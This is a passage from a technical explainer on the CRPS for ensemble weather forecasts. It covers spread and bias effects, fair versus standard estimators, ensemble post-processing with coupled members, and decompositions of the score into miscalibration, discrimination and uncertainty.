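The version with the best spread came last on both scores. By the formula, missing spread added about 10% to the CRPS of the 150 m version, which won, and about 2% to the CRPS of the unconditioned version. Restoring the right spread would improve the 150 m version's CRPS only from 0.019 m to about 0.017 m, so almost all of its lead comes from more accurate predictions. These percentages are rough, since water depths are not normally distributed. The 150 m version is probably the best of the three to build on, but its intervals are too narrow to rely on. With normal errors, its ratio of 0.45 would mean that its 90% intervals contain about 54% of outcomes.

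### What propriety guarantees

These results are consistent with the strict propriety of the CRPS, because the ideal forecaster beats both of the others at every signal strength. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that, under a proper scoring rule, an ideal forecaster, who uses the available information fully, has an expected score at least as good as that of another ideal forecaster who knows only part of the same information.

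Propriety does not determine whether the collapsed or the climatological forecaster scores better, because neither states the true distribution on the day. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper scores will rank such forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a simple case. The outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and two forecasters get the mean right but state standard deviations of σ and 1/σ, with σ above 1. The CRPS ranks the narrower forecast higher, while the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, ranks the wider one higher. The spherical score, also strictly proper, rates them equal.

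*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* states that the choice of score does not affect the ranking of forecasters if their models are correctly specified and free of estimation error, and their information is nested, meaning that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other does. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking generally depends on the score. A collapsed forecast is not correctly specified, so it fails the first condition.

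Propriety also encourages honesty only in a limited sense. Buchweitz and colleagues argue that it gives forecasters a reason to report a distribution if they are certain of it or if it fully expresses their beliefs, and that few real forecasts meet either condition. A model's output usually depends on assumptions that the forecaster doubts. Buchweitz and colleagues study a forecaster who has learned the right spread from past data but suspects that it has since changed.

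Suppose the true standard deviation is now either twice the old value or half of it, with equal probability. The best normal forecast then has a standard deviation about 15% above the old value, even though the CRPS penalizes a forecast that is too narrow less than one that is too wide. This is because the larger of the two possible values produces larger errors, which dominate the average score. Widening the forecast improves the expected score by only about 0.3%, because the score changes little near its minimum. An equal mixture of the two possible distributions would do better still, and because the CRPS is proper, no other forecast would have a better expected score.

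The guarantee also requires the average to include every case, or a selection that doesn't depend on the outcomes. Leutbecher (2024) uses an example by the statistician Sebastian Lerch in *Ensemble Verification II*, a set of ECMWF training slides. The outcomes are standard normal. Alice forecasts exactly that distribution, and Bob forecasts a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Alice wins easily over 10,000 cases. But the ten largest outcomes are typically above 3, close to Bob's mean, so Bob wins if an evaluator keeps only those. For an outcome of 3.4, Alice scores 2.84 and Bob 0.37. In the same way, testing forecasts only on storms that happened rewards forecasters for always predicting storms.

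### The best forecast of a restricted kind

Modellers also use the CRPS to choose a model's settings. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that minimising the average of a strictly proper score leads to the right settings if the model can produce the true distribution, given enough data and some technical conditions. If the model cannot produce it, the settings with the lowest average CRPS may give badly calibrated forecasts. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, found that optimising a model for a particular score helps only when the model is sufficiently compatible with the process that generates the outcomes.

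If a model must use the same standard deviation every day, the forecast with the best CRPS can have too little uncertainty. Suppose its temperature forecasts have the right mean every day, but the true standard deviation is 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled days, which are equally common. The root-mean-square error is 2.24 °C, so a forecast standard deviation of 2.24 °C would give a spread-error ratio of 1. The CRPS is lowest at a standard deviation of 1.88 °C, where the ratio is 0.84. The 90% intervals then contain nearly all outcomes on settled days, 70% on unsettled days and 85% overall.

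This under-dispersion occurs with any mixture of settled and unsettled days, as long as the errors are normal on each day and the model has to use a single normal spread. The settled days pull the best spread down more strongly than the unsettled days pull it up. If the model could use a different spread for each kind of day, the best values would be 1 °C for settled days and 3 °C for unsettled days, and the under-dispersion would disappear.

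### Bias rewards too much spread

A model that cannot correct its bias has the opposite problem. If its forecasts are centred in the wrong place, extra spread brings some of the members closer to the outcomes, and the CRPS rewards that. The derivative of the full formula with respect to s is zero when

2s/√(2 + 2s²) × exp(−b²/(2 + 2s²)) = 1.

The best ratio s is 1 without bias, 1.12 when the bias is half of ε, about 1.475 when it equals ε, and 2.51 when it is twice ε.

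Suppose ε is 2 °C and the forecasts are on average 2 °C too warm. A forecast standard deviation of 2 °C gives an expected CRPS of 1.67 °C. Raising the standard deviation to 2.95 °C, the best value for this bias, improves the score to 1.62 °C. Removing the bias and keeping the original spread would improve it to 1.13 °C. If a developer widens the ensemble and a user then removes the bias, the forecast has almost 50% too much spread and an expected CRPS of 1.18 °C.

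ECMWF's developers face this problem because they mainly judge medium-range forecasts by the CRPS of the raw model output. *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* (Leutbecher and Haiden) argues that relying on that score alone would lead developers towards spread-error ratios above 1, and users who correct the bias would then get over-dispersed forecasts. The paper recommends that developers also look at the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts when deciding how much uncertainty the ensemble should represent.

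A small bias raises the CRPS only slightly, just as a small error in the spread does, but the effect grows quickly with the size of the bias. In a forecast with s = 1, a bias of a tenth of ε raises the score by 0.5%. If the bias already equals ε, adding another tenth of ε raises the score by about 6%. When ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system from Cycle 46r1 to Cycle 47r1, the CRPS for temperature in the tropics at 250 hPa (roughly 10 km up) worsened by several per cent, although the upgrade improved forecasts in general. Leutbecher and Haiden used the formula to find the cause, changing ε, s and b from their old values to their new ones, one at a time. The change in bias accounted for 86% of the deterioration, a larger error variance for 14% and the change in spread for less than 0.1%. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 °C, but it was already about as large as ε.

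### How well the formula fits real forecasts

Real forecasts are neither homogeneous nor exactly normal, so Leutbecher and Haiden tested the formula on ECMWF's operational ensemble. They estimated ε, s and b separately for each location and lead time and compared the formula's score with the actual CRPS. The formula moderately overestimated the average score, but its seasonal averages over large regions were within 10% of the actual values. It reproduced the geographical pattern well and predicted most changes in the score well, both when they corrected the forecasts statistically and when ECMWF upgraded the model.

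Variation between settled and unsettled days may explain part of that overestimate. In the example with true standard deviations of 1 °C and 3 °C, a forecaster who states the correct standard deviation each day has an expected CRPS of 1.13 °C. The formula uses only the root-mean-square error of 2.24 °C and gives 1.26 °C, which is 12% too high.

The summary of the talk covers forecasts a few days ahead for upper-air variables such as temperature at 850 hPa, which have fairly regular distributions. The percentages in the penalty table are less reliable for rainfall or flooding, where many outcomes are exactly zero and a few are very large.

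Leutbecher and Haiden also found that the CRPS is only weakly sensitive to day-to-day variations in spread. In the fixed-spread example, the forecaster who always states a spread of 1.88 °C has an expected score of 1.20 °C, only 6.5% worse than that of a forecaster who knows which days are unsettled. If the true spread only doubled between settled and unsettled days, using a fixed spread would make the expected score 2.8% worse. A user deciding whether to cancel a flight or protect a crop may care most about which days are uncertain, but a forecaster who knows this gets only a slightly better CRPS.

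A spread-error ratio of 1 also doesn't prove that a forecast uses its information well. Suppose the ensemble mean equals the outcome plus independent noise, and the outcome and the noise each have a variance of 1. An ensemble with a standard deviation of 1 around that mean has s = 1 and a flat rank histogram, but its expected score is 0.564, the same as that of a climatological forecast. The ensemble mean varies too much from case to case. A forecaster who halved its departures from the long-term average and reduced the standard deviation to 0.71 would have an expected score of 0.399.

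*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* describes a related fault in a published forecast experiment. The rank histogram had the U shape typical of too little spread, yet the members already varied too much over the whole record. Adding random noise to each member made the spread match the error and flattened the histogram, but also increased the excess variance.

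## Estimating the CRPS from a finite ensemble

The penalties for too little spread assume that the forecaster states a whole distribution or runs an unlimited number of members. Real ensembles are finite, and software estimates their CRPS in one of two ways. The usual estimate is best on average for an ensemble with too little spread, so a forecaster who knows the right spread would improve their average score by reducing it, instead of incurring a light penalty.

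### Two ways to average the pairs

Both estimators compute the error term as the average distance from the M members to the outcome. They differ in how they average the distances between members:

- standard: (1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|
- fair: (1/M) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

In the example worked by hand, with members 1, 3 and 5 and outcome 4, the standard estimator divides the total distance over all ordered pairs, 16, by 18. This gives a spread term of 0.889 and a CRPS of 0.778. The fair estimator divides the same total by 12, which raises the spread term to 1.333 and lowers the CRPS to 0.333. The shortcut that sorts the members first works for both estimators, with M(M − 1) in place of M² for the fair one.

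Both numbers are correct, but for different interpretations of the ensemble. If the forecast consists of the values 1, 3 and 5 with a probability of one third each, its CRPS is exactly 0.778. If the three values are random draws from some wider distribution, 0.333 is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that distribution's CRPS.

### Why the standard estimator favours narrow ensembles

Because M of the M² ordered pairs match a member with itself, the average distance over all pairs is only 1 − 1/M times the average over pairs of different members. The error term has no such problem, because the average distance from a few draws to the outcome is right on average. As Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) showed in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, the expected standard score is

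CRPS of the underlying distribution + E|X − X'|/(2M).

The added term depends on the spread and the number of members, M, but not on the outcome. It acts as an extra penalty on spread. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the penalty is 0.56σ/M.

The calibrated temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C has an expected CRPS of 1.13 °C. Ten members drawn from it have an expected standard score of 1.24 °C. A collapsed ensemble with the same centre has an expected score of 1.60 °C whatever its size, because its members have no spread. Collapsing the ten-member ensemble therefore raises the expected score by 29%, compared with 41% for the full forecast distribution. With only two members, the calibrated ensemble has an expected score of 1.69 °C, which is worse than the collapsed ensemble's.

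The best choice lies between the two. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considered normal outcomes and independent normal members around the right mean. The standard score was best when the members had 0.38 of the true standard deviation for an ensemble of two, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. Ferro gives only these three values, but a general formula follows from the expected score for unbiased normal forecasts. With a = 1 − 1/M and s for the ratio of the members' standard deviation to the true one, the bracket in that score becomes √(2 + 2s²) − as. Setting its derivative to zero gives

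s = a/√(2 − a²).

The next table applies this formula. Coverage refers to the 90% interval of the distribution the members are drawn from. The last column shows how much the best narrow ensemble improves on an honest one.

| Members | Best spread ÷ true spread | Coverage of 90% interval | Gain over honest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 47% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 70% | 4.1% |
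| 8 | 0.79 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 0.90 | 86% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 89% | 0.04% |

The gain is too small to matter with fifty members, but it can be a problem with two to four, a common ensemble size when developers train a model and have to run every member at every step.

The effect is worse for rare events than the table suggests. For a yes/no event with a true probability of 25%, Ferro found that the standard Brier score is best when each member forecasts the event with probability 0 in an ensemble of two, 0.17 in an ensemble of four and 0.21 in an ensemble of eight. The same calculation for other probabilities shows that the best ensemble of M members never forecasts an event whose probability is 1/(2M) or less. The street's 1% chance of a flood one metre deep is at or below this limit for any ensemble of up to fifty members. Ten members drawn from the true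 distribution have an expected standard score of 0.0109 m, which is worse than the 0.0100 m for ten members that are always dry. When the full distributions are scored instead, the true one does better, with 0.0099 m against 0.0100 m.

### What "fair" means

Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson introduced fair scores in 2013, and Ferro formally defined them a year later. Suppose that the members are independent draws from a distribution p and the outcome is a draw from q. A score is fair if its average over both the members and the outcome is best when p equals q, whatever q is. The fair estimator of the CRPS meets this definition because its expected value is the CRPS of p, and the CRPS is proper. It needs at least two members because with one it would divide by zero. Ferro shows that the only fair scores for a single member are useless because they do not distinguish between reasonable distributions.

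For ensembles of moderate size, the choice of estimator often changes the score little. Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France. Moving from the standard to the fair estimator lowered the ECMWF score from 51 to 49 mm per month and the Météo-France score from 42 to 39 mm per month. The ranking stayed the same, and both changes were smaller than the standard errors of the scores.

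Fairness requires the members to be random draws. A forecaster who is free to choose them can always do at least as well by issuing the values with the best expected score. This is harmless under the standard estimator, because those values summarise the distribution sensibly. Bröcker showed in 2012 that they are the quantiles at levels (i − ½)/M, so a two-member ensemble should consist of the 25% and 75% quantiles.

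Under the fair estimator, a forecaster who chooses the members can exploit the score. The scoringrules documentation rewrites the fair CRPS as a sum of quantile scores at levels (i − 1)/(M − 1), which run from 0 for the lowest member to 1 for the highest. It is therefore best to place the lowest member below every possible outcome and the highest above, and moving them further out does not worsen the score. If a forecaster issues 0 °C and 40 °C every day as a two-member ensemble and the temperature falls in between, the standard score is 10 °C. The fair score is zero, the best possible, because the error term and the spread term are both 20 °C.

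### The almost fair score

Even with honest sampling, the fair score can fail to penalise a large error in an individual case. If every member but one equals the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. For example, if the outcome is 4 and the members are 4, 4 and 100, the error term and the fair spread term are both 96/3 = 32, so the score is zero. The standard estimator gives 10.7.

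This follows from fairness, at least for yes/no events. Ferro proves that a fair score must give an ensemble with a single wrong member the same score as a perfect one. If the score penalized that one member, a forecaster who thought an event unlikely could improve the expected score by never letting a member forecast it. The CRPS adds up scores for yes/no events over all thresholds, so its fair version also doesn't penalize a single wrong member at any threshold.

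An evaluator who averages over many cases can ignore this, but a developer who trains a model cannot always do so. To save computing time, training often uses numbers with few digits, which makes exact ties between members and outcomes more likely, and the score then gives no signal to pull a stray member back. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, the description of a machine-learned weather model from ECMWF, therefore introduced a mixture that they call the almost fair CRPS:

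almost fair = α × fair + (1 − α) × standard.

They set α to 0.95. In the example with the members 4, 4 and 100, the score is now 0.53, so the stray member is penalised again. They also rearranged the sum so that every term is zero or positive, because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses precision.

The mixture reintroduces a small reward for forecasts that are too narrow. Its expected spread term is 1 − (1 − α)/M times the true one. With α = 0.95, the mixture has the same bias with two members as the standard score has with forty, and the same bias with four members as the standard score has with eighty. For normal forecasts, the spread that scores best is 0.95 of the true spread with two members and 0.98 with four. Lang and colleagues trained a version with a grid spacing of about 110 km on four members and one with about 30 km on two, so the bias is small in both. ECMWF's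 developers have kept the setting, using it as the baseline in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026).

### When members share information

The members of AIFS-CRPS run separately, each with its own random noise, so they fit the assumption behind the fair score. Other methods let the members influence one another. A common example is post-processing (the statistical correction of a model's raw output) that adjusts each member using the whole ensemble. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows that the fair score is then no longer fair and can reward too much spread.

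Roberts begins with a case simple enough to solve exactly. As in the earlier simulation, the outcome is a signal μ plus noise. Each member is μ plus its own independent noise. The variances are vₛ for the signal, vₘ for the members' noise and vₒ for the outcome's noise. A linear correction then replaces each member xₖ with

b x̄ + c(xₖ − x̄),

where x̄ is the ensemble mean. The coefficient b rescales the ensemble mean, and c rescales each member's distance from it. If vₘ equals vₒ, the raw forecasts are already calibrated and the correction should leave them alone, with b = c = 1.

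Minimising the expected score gives something else. Both estimators lead to the same b:

b = M vₛ/(M vₛ + vₘ).

With V = vₛvₘ/(M vₛ + vₘ) + vₒ, the variance of the corrected mean's error, the values of c are

- standard: √(M/(M + 1)) × √(V/vₘ)
- fair: M/√((M − 1)(M − 2)) × √(V/vₘ).

The table shows the results when all three variances are 1. The variance ratio is the total variance of the members over all occasions divided by the variance of the outcomes, and it should be 1.

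| Members | Score minimised | b | c | Spread-error ratio | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | standard | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | fair | 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 10 | standard | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | fair | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 100 | standard | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | fair | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Minimising the standard score keeps the spread consistent with the error but makes the forecasts vary too little from case to case. (Roberts once calls them "over-active", but the variance ratios show the opposite.) Minimising the fair score more than doubles the spread of a three-member ensemble, even though that spread was correct to begin with.

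The fair score of that inflated ensemble averages 0.446, which is better than the ideal forecaster's 0.564. No forecast based on the same information can beat the ideal forecaster, so the estimator cannot be measuring the CRPS here. A large c pushes each member away from the mean of all three, so when one member is high, the others tend to be low. Given the signal, the correlation between any two members is −0.43, close to −0.5, the lowest value that all three pairs can share. The members therefore lie further apart than independent draws from the same distribution would, and the fair estimator counts the extra distance as spread. Each member's distribution has a true CRPS of 0.665, worse than the raw forecast's.

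The standard estimator gives the distance between members a smaller weight, so this kind of dependence distorts it less. With two members, no value of c is best for the fair score, because widening the pair always lowers the expected score. The expected score approaches zero as the pair widens, because the outcome then almost always falls between the two members.

Roberts finds the same pattern when the raw forecasts need correcting. If the members' noise has half the standard deviation of the outcome's noise, c should be 2. With three members, the fair score gives c = 4.40 and the standard score gives c = 1.80. With ten members, the values are 2.39 and 1.93. The distortion also grows as the signal weakens. Roberts considers the standard score a defensible compromise for fairly predictable quantities and about ten members. Neither estimator gives a good result for forecasts several weeks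 ahead, where the signal is weak.

### Subseasonal temperature forecasts

Roberts then tested a neural network called the ensemble transformer on ECMWF's 46-day forecasts of weekly mean temperature near the ground. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Here the attention runs across the ensemble members, so each member's correction depends on how the others depart from the ensemble mean. Roberts trained the network with the fair CRPS on forecasts for 1959–2017, once with nine members and once with three.

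With nine ensemble members, the network reached a low fair CRPS, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. With three members, the fair CRPS was much lower, but the spread was 2.8 times the error, and both spread and error were about ten times as large as in the raw forecasts. The linear example predicts spread-error ratios of 1.27 for nine members and 2.45 for three, so it seems to explain most of the failure.

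A test on later years did not reveal the fault, because the new ensembles had the same size and the same dependence, but a test on a larger ensemble did. Roberts applied the nine-member version to 100-member forecasts from the same weather model, available for 24 start dates. With the average bias removed, the nine-member scores suggested a significant improvement on the raw forecasts in weeks 2 to 6, but the 100-member scores were apparently worse than those of the raw forecasts. The 100-member comparison is less certain because it covers only 24 start dates, but the linear example is consistent with it. In that example, the correction tuned on three members would give an infinitely large ensemble an expected CRPS of 0.73, compared with 0.56 without correction.

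The proposed remedy is to process each member separately. Roberts's "trajectory transformer" has almost the same architecture, but its attention runs across the weeks of a single member's forecast. No information passes between members, so the fair CRPS remains fair. Versions trained on three and on nine members gave nearly identical results, and the effect on the score was about the same for 9-member and 100-member forecasts. The spread-error ratios stayed close to 1.

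The drawback is that the network must correct the ensemble's mean and spread without taking the ensemble as input. Most of the improvement came from removing the average bias, and when Roberts excluded this contribution, the corrected forecasts for week 1 were slightly worse than the raw ones. Roberts presents the method as a proof of concept. Developers could also train on large ensembles, if the dependence fades as the number of members grows, or enforce calibration through an added term in the training objective.

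A score that is fair for dependent members would be a more general solution, but Ferro's results show that a useful one does not always exist. A modified Brier score is fair if every pair of members has the same known correlation, but not if the evaluator estimates that correlation from the ensemble under test. For another simple form of dependence between two members, no useful fair score exists.

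### Which estimator to use

The fair estimator is the natural choice for judging a model's underlying distribution from independent samples. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends a correction to the logarithmic score for the same purpose, and for comparing ensembles of different sizes. Members that start from the same estimate of today's weather still count as independent, because they only need to be independent given that estimate. If removing one member would change the values of the others, the members are coupled.

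Neither estimator is safe to use alone when ensemble members are coupled. The evaluator should also check the spread-error ratio and the total variance, and score the ensemble at the size users will receive. Roberts warns against treating a reported CRPS for such forecasts as a definitive measure of quality without a separate calibration check.

The standard estimator is better suited to forecasts that people use as they are. Someone who reads probabilities directly off ten members assigns zero probability to values above the highest or below the lowest, yet the outcome falls outside that range 18% of the time for a calibrated ensemble of ten. The standard score penalises this error, unlike the fair score. The scoringrules package uses the standard version by default because people generally have to make decisions with the members they have.

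In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) score Google's 64-member weather model with the biased version for a similar reason, which is that it reflects the skill users receive rather than the skill of a theoretical ensemble of unlimited size. Their other reason is that the members come from two separately trained networks, which violates the assumption of independent draws from one distribution. But they used the fair estimator for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, since they had downloaded only 48 of its 51 members. For a calibrated ensemble of 48 members, the correction lowers the score by about 2%, so mixing the estimators slightly favours ECMWF's ensemble.

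The standard and fair scores can rank ensembles of unequal size differently. Suppose one service issues ten calibrated members with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and another issues fifty with a standard deviation of 2.08 °C. The standard scores average 1.24 °C and 1.20 °C, so the second service does better. The fair scores average 1.13 °C and 1.17 °C, so the first does better, because its model is better. A user who can only have the members as issued should prefer the second service, while a developer choosing which model to build on should prefer the first.

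Ferro and colleagues also give a way to adjust a standard score for a different number of members. The adjusted score for K members is the score for M members minus (K − M)/(2KM) times the average distance between different members. For the ensemble 1, 3 and 5, that distance is 2.667, so the score of 0.778 becomes 0.467 for ten members and 0.333, the fair score, for an unlimited number. A simpler version multiplies the score by M(K + 1)/(K(M + 1)), but it assumes a perfect ensemble. For a collapsed ensemble, whose members are all the same, it would give a better score for a larger number of members, even though adding identical members cannot improve the score.

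### The missing half

A more basic mistake is to leave out the factor ½ in the spread term. For unbiased normal forecasts, the expected score then becomes

(ε/√π)[√(2 + 2s²) − 2s],

which falls without limit as the spread grows. With an error of 2 °C, a point forecast scores 1.60 °C and an honest forecast scores zero. A forecast with a standard deviation of 4 °C scores −0.95 °C, and one with 20 °C scores −6.5 °C. A model trained on this formula would learn to widen its forecasts forever. The CRPS can never be negative, so a negative value is a sure sign of an error.

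This mistake is easy to make because some programs count each pair of members twice, which requires the ½, and others count each pair once, which doesn't. A test with the ensemble 1, 3 and 5 and the outcome 4 will expose it. Correct code returns 0.778 for the standard estimator and 0.333 for the fair one, while code that wrongly omits the ½ returns −0.111 and −1.000. A test with only two members can miss the error, because the standard estimator without the ½ then equals the fair one.

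## Splitting an average CRPS into miscalibration and information

Different faults can produce the same average CRPS, even when it is computed correctly. In the simulation where signal and noise have equal variance, the collapsed forecaster, which states no spread, and the climatological forecaster, which ignores the signal, both score 0.798. An evaluator who has only the forecasts and the outcomes needs a way to tell these faults apart.

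The error and spread terms can reveal a collapse, but they do not show how much the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster sees the signal μ but gets its sign wrong every time, and issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. The spread term is 0.56, the same as the ideal forecaster's. The error term is 1.95, worse than the climatological forecaster's 1.60. Yet the forecast contains as much information as the ideal one, because a user who noticed the mistake could recover the ideal forecast by reversing the sign of the mean.

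### Scoring three forecasts on the same outcomes

The standard solution is to work out how well users could do once they had learned from experience what each forecast means. The evaluator scores three forecasts on the same outcomes:

- the forecast as issued
- a recalibrated version, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes on all occasions when the forecaster issued that same forecast
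- the unconditional distribution of outcomes, which is the same on every occasion.

Miscalibration is the score of the issued forecast minus the score of the recalibrated one. Discrimination is the score of the unconditional distribution minus the score of the recalibrated forecast. Uncertainty is the score of the unconditional distribution. It follows that

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

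Murphy introduced a split of this kind for the Brier score in 1973, and Siegert showed in 2017 that it amounts to comparing three scores, as Arnold, Walz and colleagues recount in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2024). Meteorologists often call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". *Calibration in Context* (2026) applies the same method to classifiers, which assign cases to categories.

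Suppose a service gives a 20% chance of rain on fifty days and an 80% chance on another fifty. It rains on 15 of the first fifty days and 35 of the second. The Brier score is 0.22. Recalibration replaces 20% with 30% and 80% with 70%, which lowers the score to 0.21. Forecasting the overall frequency of 50% every day would score 0.25. The miscalibration is therefore 0.01, the discrimination 0.04 and the uncertainty 0.25. The forecasts are slightly too extreme, but separating wet days from dry ones lowers the score by four times as much as the miscalibration raises it.

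The recipe works for any proper score. For the CRPS, let F be the issued forecast, H the distribution of outcomes given that forecast, and G the unconditional distribution. In the general form that Waghmare and Ziegel give, the parts are

- miscalibration: the average of ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz
- discrimination: the average of ∫ (G(z) − H(z))² dz
- uncertainty: ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz.

None of the terms can be negative. Miscalibration compares each forecast with the outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issues it. Discrimination uses the stated probabilities only to sort the occasions into groups.

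### Equal totals from unequal parts

The next table applies the recipe to the simulation in which the signal μ and the noise each have variance 1. The "half spread" and "shifted" forecasters both see μ, but the first states half the true standard deviation and the second centres the forecast one unit too high.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
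| Ideal | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Half spread | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.610 |
| Collapsed | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Shifted | 0.271 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Wrong sign | 0.826 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 1.390 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

The collapsed and climatological forecasters have the same average CRPS, but their miscalibration and discrimination differ. The collapsed forecaster's ability to tell cases apart gives it a discrimination of 0.234, which is cancelled by an equal miscalibration from its false certainty. Both components are zero for the climatological forecaster. If the signal variance were 4 instead of 1, the collapsed forecaster's discrimination would rise to 0.697 and its miscalibration would stay at 0.234.

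All forecasters who see μ have the same discrimination, whatever spread they state, because μ can be recovered from each of their forecasts. Discrimination therefore differs from sharpness, since collapsing an ensemble makes it sharper but no more informative.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) extends the idea by comparing the forecast with everything the forecaster could have known, which in the simulation is the signal μ. The average score is the sum of miscalibration, the information that the forecast leaves out, and the randomness that remains for someone who knows μ. These terms are 0.234, 0 and 0.564 for the collapsed forecaster, and 0, 0.234 and 0.564 for the climatological forecaster. A fourth term covers cases in which the true probabilities vary for reasons that nobody observes. Outside simulations, evaluators rarely know the best possible use of the available information,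 so they usually have to use the three-part split.

For the Gaussian model, Leutbecher and Haiden give the parts in closed form. If C is the expected CRPS, ε the standard deviation of the error of the ensemble mean and ω the standard deviation of the outcomes, then

- miscalibration = C − ε/√π
- discrimination = (ω − ε)/√π
- uncertainty = ω/√π.

These formulas reproduce every row of the table except the one for the wrong sign. They treat only bias and wrong spread as miscalibration, so they do not detect an ensemble mean that varies too much from case to case. In an earlier example, the ensemble mean was the outcome plus independent noise, the outcome and the noise each had a variance of 1, and the spread around the mean was right. The formulas give this ensemble a miscalibration and a discrimination of zero. Both are 0.165 by the full recipe, because a user could lower the score from 0.564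 to 0.399 by shrinking the forecasts towards the long-term average.

### Auto-calibration and the trouble with real data

The recipe rests on the strictest form of calibration. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all the occasions when the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution:

F(z) = P(Y ≤ z | F) for every threshold z.

The condition after the bar is the whole forecast, not just its probability at z. The ideal and climatological forecasters are both auto-calibrated. Miscalibration is zero exactly when the forecaster is auto-calibrated.

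In 2005, Candille and Talagrand proposed computing the split directly from this definition. The evaluator groups identical forecasts and replaces each with the distribution of outcomes observed in its group. With real ensembles, this method fails because the forecaster almost never issues the same distribution twice. Each group then holds a single outcome, so the "recalibrated" forecast predicts that outcome with certainty and has a CRPS of zero. The whole CRPS is therefore counted as miscalibration, and discrimination equals uncertainty, however good or bad the forecast is. Arnold and colleagues call such a split degenerate.

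Grouping similar forecasts avoids this, but the result then depends on how the evaluator chooses the groups. The other versions of the split avoid it by using only a weaker form of calibration.

### One threshold or one quantile at a time

The CRPS is an integral of Brier scores, so an evaluator can split the Brier score at each threshold and add up the parts. At a threshold of 21 °C, each forecast gives a probability that the temperature will be 21 °C or lower. The evaluator sorts the days by that probability and calculates how often the temperature was that low at each probability. Higher stated probabilities should go with higher observed frequencies. Where the frequencies fall instead, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm merges neighbouring groups until they no longer do. If equally large groups with stated probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% had observed frequencies of 12%, 25% and 19%,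 the algorithm would merge the last two and give both 22%.

Miscalibration in this Brier-based version is zero if the forecast is threshold calibrated, which means that for every threshold, each stated probability is right on average over all occasions when it was stated. The quantile-based version applies the same condition to quantiles. For example, a stated 90% quantile must be the 90% quantile of the outcomes on all occasions when the forecaster stated that value.

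Treating thresholds separately can hide faults. Arnold and colleagues analyse an example by Gneiting and Resin in which the outcome takes one of three values. If the values are 0, 1 and 2 and the three forecasts are equally common, the probabilities are as follows.

| Forecast | Stated probabilities of 0, 1, 2 | True probabilities of 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
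| Middle | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 50%, 40% |
| High | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The middle and high forecasts both give a 25% chance of 0. The true chances are 10% and 40%, which average 25%, so an evaluator who looks only at the stated 25% finds nothing wrong. The same happens at the other threshold. The Brier-based and quantile-based versions therefore both give zero miscalibration, although two of the three stated probabilities in every row are wrong. The full recipe gives a miscalibration of 0.030 out of an average CRPS of 0.417.

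The recalibrated forecasts can also be invalid probability distributions. The evaluator adjusts each threshold separately, so a recalibrated forecast may give a higher probability to "1 or less" than to "2 or less". Recalibrated quantiles can cross in the same way.

### Isotonic calibration

Arnold and colleagues propose a version that recalibrates whole distributions and works even when no forecast occurs twice. It uses an ordering of the forecasts in which lower forecasts should go with lower outcomes. One forecast is lower than another if, at every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability of an outcome at or below that threshold.

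The evaluator then recalibrates the forecasts with isotonic distributional regression. This method assigns a distribution to each occasion to minimise the average CRPS, while keeping the order of the original forecasts. A forecast is isotonically calibrated if the method would leave it unchanged given unlimited data.

Miscalibration and discrimination cannot be negative here, because the original forecasts and the unconditional distribution both respect the order and so are among the candidates. The evaluator has no settings to choose. Auto-calibration implies isotonic calibration, which implies threshold and quantile calibration. The isotonic miscalibration is therefore never larger than the Candille–Talagrand value and never smaller than the Brier-based or quantile-based values.

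In the example with three values, the miscalibration term is 0.015, half of the full miscalibration. The low and middle forecasts both give a 75% chance of "1 or less", while the true chances are 90% and 60%. The method corrects these probabilities because the lower forecast has the higher true chance, as the order of the forecasts implies. The middle and high forecasts both give a 25% chance of 0, while the true chances are 10% and 40%. Here the lower forecast has the lower true chance, contrary to the order, so the method leaves both probabilities at 25%.

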